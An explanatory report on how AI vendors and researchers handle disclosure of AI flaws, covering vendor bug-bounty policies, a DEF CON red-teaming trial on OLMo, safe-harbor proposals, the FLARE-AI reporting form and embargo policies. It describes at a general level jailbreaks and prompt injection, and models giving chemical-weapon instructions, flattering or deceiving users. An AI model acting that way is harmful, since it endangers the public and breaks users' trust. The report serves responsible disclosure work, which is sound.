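Vendors' reasons for rejecting reports of AI flaws reflect the assumptions behind ordinary disclosure. Five excluded behaviour they couldn't reproduce consistently, and two, including OpenAI, said some problems could not be fixed directly. Eight wanted a demonstrable security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Google raises several of these objections to jailbreak reports in its policy, noting that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

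Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) say how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
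- Silent vendors (115) have a way to report flaws but haven't updated their policies for AI. For 49 of them, the bug bounty platform that hosts the policy has added a category for AI flaws anyway.
- Restrictive vendors (103) are mostly the 96 with no channel at all. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

The name "restrictive" is misleading because the group consists largely of companies that have no policy at all. The boundaries between groups are also slightly imprecise. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports total 53, but the study counts only 48 vendors as mentioning AI vulnerabilities.

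A larger limit is that vendors' practices can differ from their policies. The policy for Cursor, an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI, yet Cursor has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. The researchers also couldn't see private bug bounty programmes or companies' internal testing. Their sample leaves out smaller firms that add somebody else's model to a simple product, and an early look suggested that such firms hadn't adopted explicit AI policies.

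Smaller firms that build AI applications may not control the models inside them. A researcher who finds a flaw in such an application may not know which model it uses or whether to report the flaw to the model's developer. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports or tell researchers where to send them.

### Do AI vulnerabilities need their own rules?

Piao and colleagues set out two views of AI vulnerabilities. On the first, what matters is whether someone can violate a security property such as confidentiality. If an attacker can extract customers' data, the vendor should fix the flaw whether the attack went through a database query or a chatbot. On the second, AI vulnerabilities are distinct because they exploit rules that a model learned from data instead of instructions that a programmer wrote. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure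 for AI*, likewise argue that ML models need a specialised approach. Piao and colleagues also cite a 2024 SEI report by Householder, Sarvepalli and others, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, on how the probabilistic behaviour of AI makes its flaws harder to classify, report and fix.

The policies appear to favour the first view, though partly because of how they are worded. Where vendors described an AI flaw by the security goal it violates, they accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions (91%), but a company that writes "access to another customer's data" into its policy has already named a harm it wants to hear about. Prompt injection is better evidence because the term describes a method without specifying the result. GitLab's prompt injection flaw got an ordinary CVE record and Cursor's got an ordinary patch, apparently because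 both had results that any security team would recognise.

The first view is harder to apply to jailbreaks. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability depends on a security policy, and a chatbot's developer may well have a policy against giving instructions for making weapons. CERT/CC and DeepSeek seem to have disagreed about whether that is a *security* policy. Looking only at the violated property doesn't settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, since somebody still has to decide which of a vendor's rules count as security policy.

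The second view fits better once a vendor has accepted a report, since a model's errors are hard to reproduce and to fix. Four of the nine most supportive vendors have written separate severity ratings for AI flaws. But of 33 bug bounty programmes with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 pay for them on the same scale as other flaws, nine pay more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four pay less.

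So the ordinary test seems good enough for deciding whether most AI flaws are vulnerabilities, but reproducing, rating and fixing them often requires separate rules. Vendors' policies are imperfect evidence for either view, though, because companies have an interest in excluding problems that they can't fix and would have to pay for. Outside pressure also affects these policies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* contrasts two Anthropic programmes. The one for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is tightly closed, while the one for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model pays nothing but is open to anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement, and lets people publish once they have agreed the timing. Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber abilities,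 and AI Frontiers thinks this pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does.

Neither view helps much when the reported flaw is that a model is biased or makes things up. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors to about 320 publicly reported AI incidents and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of them. News coverage probably inflates that share, since quietly patched data leaks rarely make the news. Still, only 5% of the vendors accept reports of such problems under their disclosure policies.

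## How would later proposals change the process?

A researcher who finds that a hiring model penalizes women has few places to report it, because most vendors limit their disclosure policies to security. Cattell and colleagues' 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, would solve this by replacing the security requirement with a test of whether a model behaves as its developer said it would. Other proposals change who is told about a flaw, how reports reach them and how long everyone keeps it confidential.

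### Flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent means what the developer says the model is for and how well it should perform. Scope means the model's limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. If a developer advertises its hiring model as free of demographic bias, then bias is a flaw, even if nobody has attacked the model.

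The developer would therefore have to write down its promises. Many developers already publish a model card, a document describing a model's uses and performance, and the proposal would extend it to cover the whole system. For example, a language model's card might list hate speech as a possible output, while the card for a chatbot built on that model includes a promise that a filter will block it. If hate speech regularly got past the filter, that would then be a flaw in the chatbot.

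One of the proposal's sample promises is for a malware detector that misses 10% of malicious files. The detector's card states this rate, so one missed file doesn't contradict it. Suppose a researcher tries 50 malicious files. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, she has a 1 − 0.9^50 chance, or 99.5%, of finding at least one miss. Now suppose she picks 200 malicious files at random and the detector misses 40. At a 10% miss rate, she should have seen about 20 misses, and the chance of 40 or more is less than 1 in 50,000, so the card is probably wrong. But if she had tested 400 files, found 40 misses and left 200 of the successes out of her report, the detector's miss rate would have been 10%, as stated on the card.

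There are exceptions, such as outputs so bad that a developer won't tolerate even one. A repeatable method of getting past a spam filter is also more useful to report than thousands of emails the filter happened to miss.

Under the proposal, a reporter submits examples of the model's behaviour and explains how they contradict the model card. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at private data that the vendor won't show the reporter. Software would rerun accepted examples automatically, and again after each update, because retraining can bring back an old flaw.

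The main weakness is that vendors decide what to promise in their model cards, so a developer that promises very little will have very few flaws under this process. For example, Cattell and colleagues found Mistral's card for one of its base models too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause that would add a use to the card once enough people had adopted it, whether or not the developer intended it. That would help, but somebody would have to count the users and persuade the vendor to accept the result. The panel would also take away the vendor's final say, and it isn't obvious why a reluctant vendor would agree to that.

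### Two days at DEF CON

The proposal had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. There, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). The organisers had deliberately given it a model card with unachievable claims. In two days the participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

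Judges asked whether each flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the judges only the failures.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, typically because the participant had found only one prompt that produced a harmful answer. One example is enough to prove many software vulnerabilities, but it didn't show that OLMo failed systematically. On the first day the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a wider failure. Participants then realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, and the judges stopped paying for single prompts by the end of the day.

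Both decisions affected one security engineer, who had been frustrated when the judges rejected his individual prompts. The $50 payments kept him participating, and the stricter rule led him to gather better evidence. He eventually won $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues recommend that vendors pay for a limited number of single examples.

The trial also showed how hard it can be to identify which part of a system is flawed. OLMo ran with a separate safety filter, WildGuard. While judging reports, the staff discovered that this setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, the setup prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, but OLMo sometimes answered anyway. A guaranteed refusal would have been safer. Participants couldn't see this arrangement, so they couldn't tell whether a flaw was in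 the model, the filter or the connection between them.

Another participant noticed that the card seemed to support every common use, including legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, so the team changed the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues say this makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that chatbots had made up. That seems optimistic, because the edit didn't stop OLMo giving legal advice, and a lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citations probably hasn't read its model card. More generally, if a flaw is a model's failure to do what its card says, a vendor can remove the flaw by changing the card.

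McGregor and colleagues suggest that vendors could instead list the uses for which they have evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported. They think a mixture of the two approaches is probably best. A list of supported uses would make vendors gather evidence before anyone reports a problem, but it would be awkward for companies that market their models for nearly every use.

The trial was a weaker test of other parts of the proposal. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but they were not an independent panel with the power to overrule a vendor. The event was also very public, and McGregor and colleagues left open what vendors should disclose and when. Reviewing 200 reports took specialists in law and other fields, as well as a lot of in-person discussion, which would not be possible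 for a company with millions of users.

### Telling the people who use the model

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that disclosures should focus more on users because vendors often can't repair an ML system. CERT/CC already publishes for users, but only after giving the vendor time to prepare a fix.

One example is a competition to protect image classifiers from adversarial inputs. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images and cut the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62%, and attacks still worked more than half the time. In another case, OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

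Telling only the vendor achieves little in such cases, but users may still protect themselves by adding a second sensor, turning off face recognition on a phone that holds sensitive data, or no longer using the system. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want disclosures to emphasise workarounds over patches. They note that the UK government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw would not make the software secure. Applying that reasoning to ML could leave users unaware of the risks in many systems.

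Lohn and Hoffman also recommend that disclosures include working examples of attacks. Some models adapt to each user's voice or face, so a security team can't tell from a version number whether its own copy is vulnerable and may have to try the attack. They considered sharing these examples fairly safe because attacks on ML were unreliable outside the laboratory. For instance, a pattern meant to hide a missile launcher from a recognition system could fail because of a single video frame taken from the wrong angle.

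This part of their argument is now weaker for chatbots. CERT/CC's two jailbreaks worked on several companies' products with almost the same wording. In research described by AI Frontiers, simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. There is still a good case for warning users, but for dangerous jailbreaks it would be safer to publish the effects and workarounds and give the prompts only to people who need them for testing.

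### Protecting reporters

Testing an AI model for flaws often means asking it for things its developer forbids, so researchers can lose their accounts for doing it. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called for both legal and technical protection for good-faith research.

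*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, includes safe harbor among its three proposals, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises. Researchers would use a standard report and follow rules such as protecting users' privacy. Companies would promise not to sue them or ban their accounts. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports between companies and publicly track how each company responded. The paper also calls for disclosure programmes, modelled on those for software, that give researchers an authorised way to report.

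Cohen and Sherrets, two of the co-authors, say in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that terms of service can deter researchers by banning "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". HackerOne runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other companies, so it would benefit if more AI developers wanted such programmes. But software researchers had reported the same fear of legal action years earlier.

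A safe harbor wouldn't remove the secrecy agreements that some programmes require. According to AI Frontiers, researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks can't publish without permission, even after a fix. It's unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same problem. A coordination centre can do little about a flaw that a researcher has agreed not to share. AI Frontiers proposes narrower agreements that let researchers warn other affected developers immediately and describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

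A researcher without such an agreement may get no response. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

### One form, many recipients

The FLARE-AI website is an attempt to build part of the 2025 proposal. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and groups that collect AI incidents. Only three let reporters stay anonymous, and nine had a route to public disclosure. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Recipients said that to set priorities they needed to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this information.

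Eight of the 12 had processes for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, CERT/CC and bug bounty platforms. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted details, such as whether someone had used Claude through Anthropic's website or another company's coding tool. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had actually found.

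The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It starts with three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two questions determine which ones come next. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.

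The form accepts reports of more kinds of flaws than Cattell and colleagues' process would. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability but isn't limited to security. A problem could still count as a flaw if the developer's model card made no promise about it, although people may disagree about what an unwritten policy requires.

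Once the form is complete, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter chooses who gets the report. FLARE-AI then produces a file that the recipients' software can read. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI doesn't store it.

One possible recipient of the reports is VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for handling disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University says linking to VINCE will let CERT/CC check whether other products share a flaw, assign CVE IDs and publish Vulnerability Notes. This gives the ordinary disclosure process a new source of reports, but a report of biased hiring advice still wouldn't qualify for a CVE ID. An incident database might record it, though that wouldn't oblige anyone to fix the model.

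According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC) *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will accept reports only through its new platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026. CERT/CC's older platform will stay open, but anyone who wants CISA to act will have to use the new one. This is unhelpful for a project meant to reduce the number of forms.

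FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Longpre and colleagues had not measured whether it led people to report more flaws or helped developers fix them faster, and they left its effects on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research.

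More reports would not necessarily mean more fixes. At DEF CON, the judges rejected most reports at the first stage, and a system that sends the same weak report to a dozen companies could make each of them review and reject it. A coordinator such as CERT/CC would still have to get the recipients to agree on a publication date and keep the report confidential until then.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

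Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sets different rules for different kinds of flaw in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. It generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing. The two sides can agree to a longer wait if the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

Transluce requires a security vulnerability to be reproducible, to be widely regarded as undesirable, to give malicious people meaningful help in causing harm soon, and to have a feasible technical fix. The category includes the most serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. But a universal jailbreak may be dangerous precisely because nobody has a reliable fix, and it would then fail the last condition.

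Most of what Transluce studies falls under "behavioral flaws", such as flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people with mental health problems. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing these flaws, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public.

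Transluce has a good argument for treating some of these flaws differently. Suppose a chatbot encourages distressed users to stop taking their medication. An attacker would gain little from learning this, while users and their families could act on it immediately. If the developer has no fix, two months of secrecy would only leave more people relying on the chatbot. Many ML researchers already publish without notifying developers first, but Transluce says when it would do so and why.

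The risk is that the finder decides with incomplete information. The developer may know of a fix that Transluce doesn't, or may be about to release one. Transluce also has an interest in publishing its research. Another evaluator could use the same three factors and reach the opposite conclusion. Some flaws don't fit neatly into either category. For example, a method for making a chatbot produce extremist propaganda could help both a parent choosing a product and somebody who wants propaganda.

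Transluce can partly address this by withholding dangerous details. But it may skip advance notice for developers who don't offer safe harbor or who have retaliated against researchers. That gives developers a reason to treat researchers better, but if one doesn't, its users may be harmed. Even a few days' notice would let a developer correct a factual error or prepare a warning. A coordinator could give a second opinion when the finder and the developer disagree about the risk.

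Embargoes for ordinary software are meanwhile getting shorter. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the embargo on flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says AI models make it more likely that somebody else will find the same bug, and can help write the fix. The policy still allows more time when a fix requires a change to a technical standard or is hard to deploy.

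Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that secrecy now protects much less because attackers can use their own AI models to find the bug. He thinks the scarce resource is the time needed to work out which reports are real.

Only half of this reasoning carries over easily to flaws in AI models. Other people may well rediscover a jailbreak quickly, particularly if it uses simple techniques. But an AI that can patch a few lines of code can't necessarily make another model stop flattering its users, so a shorter embargo could expire long before a fix is available.
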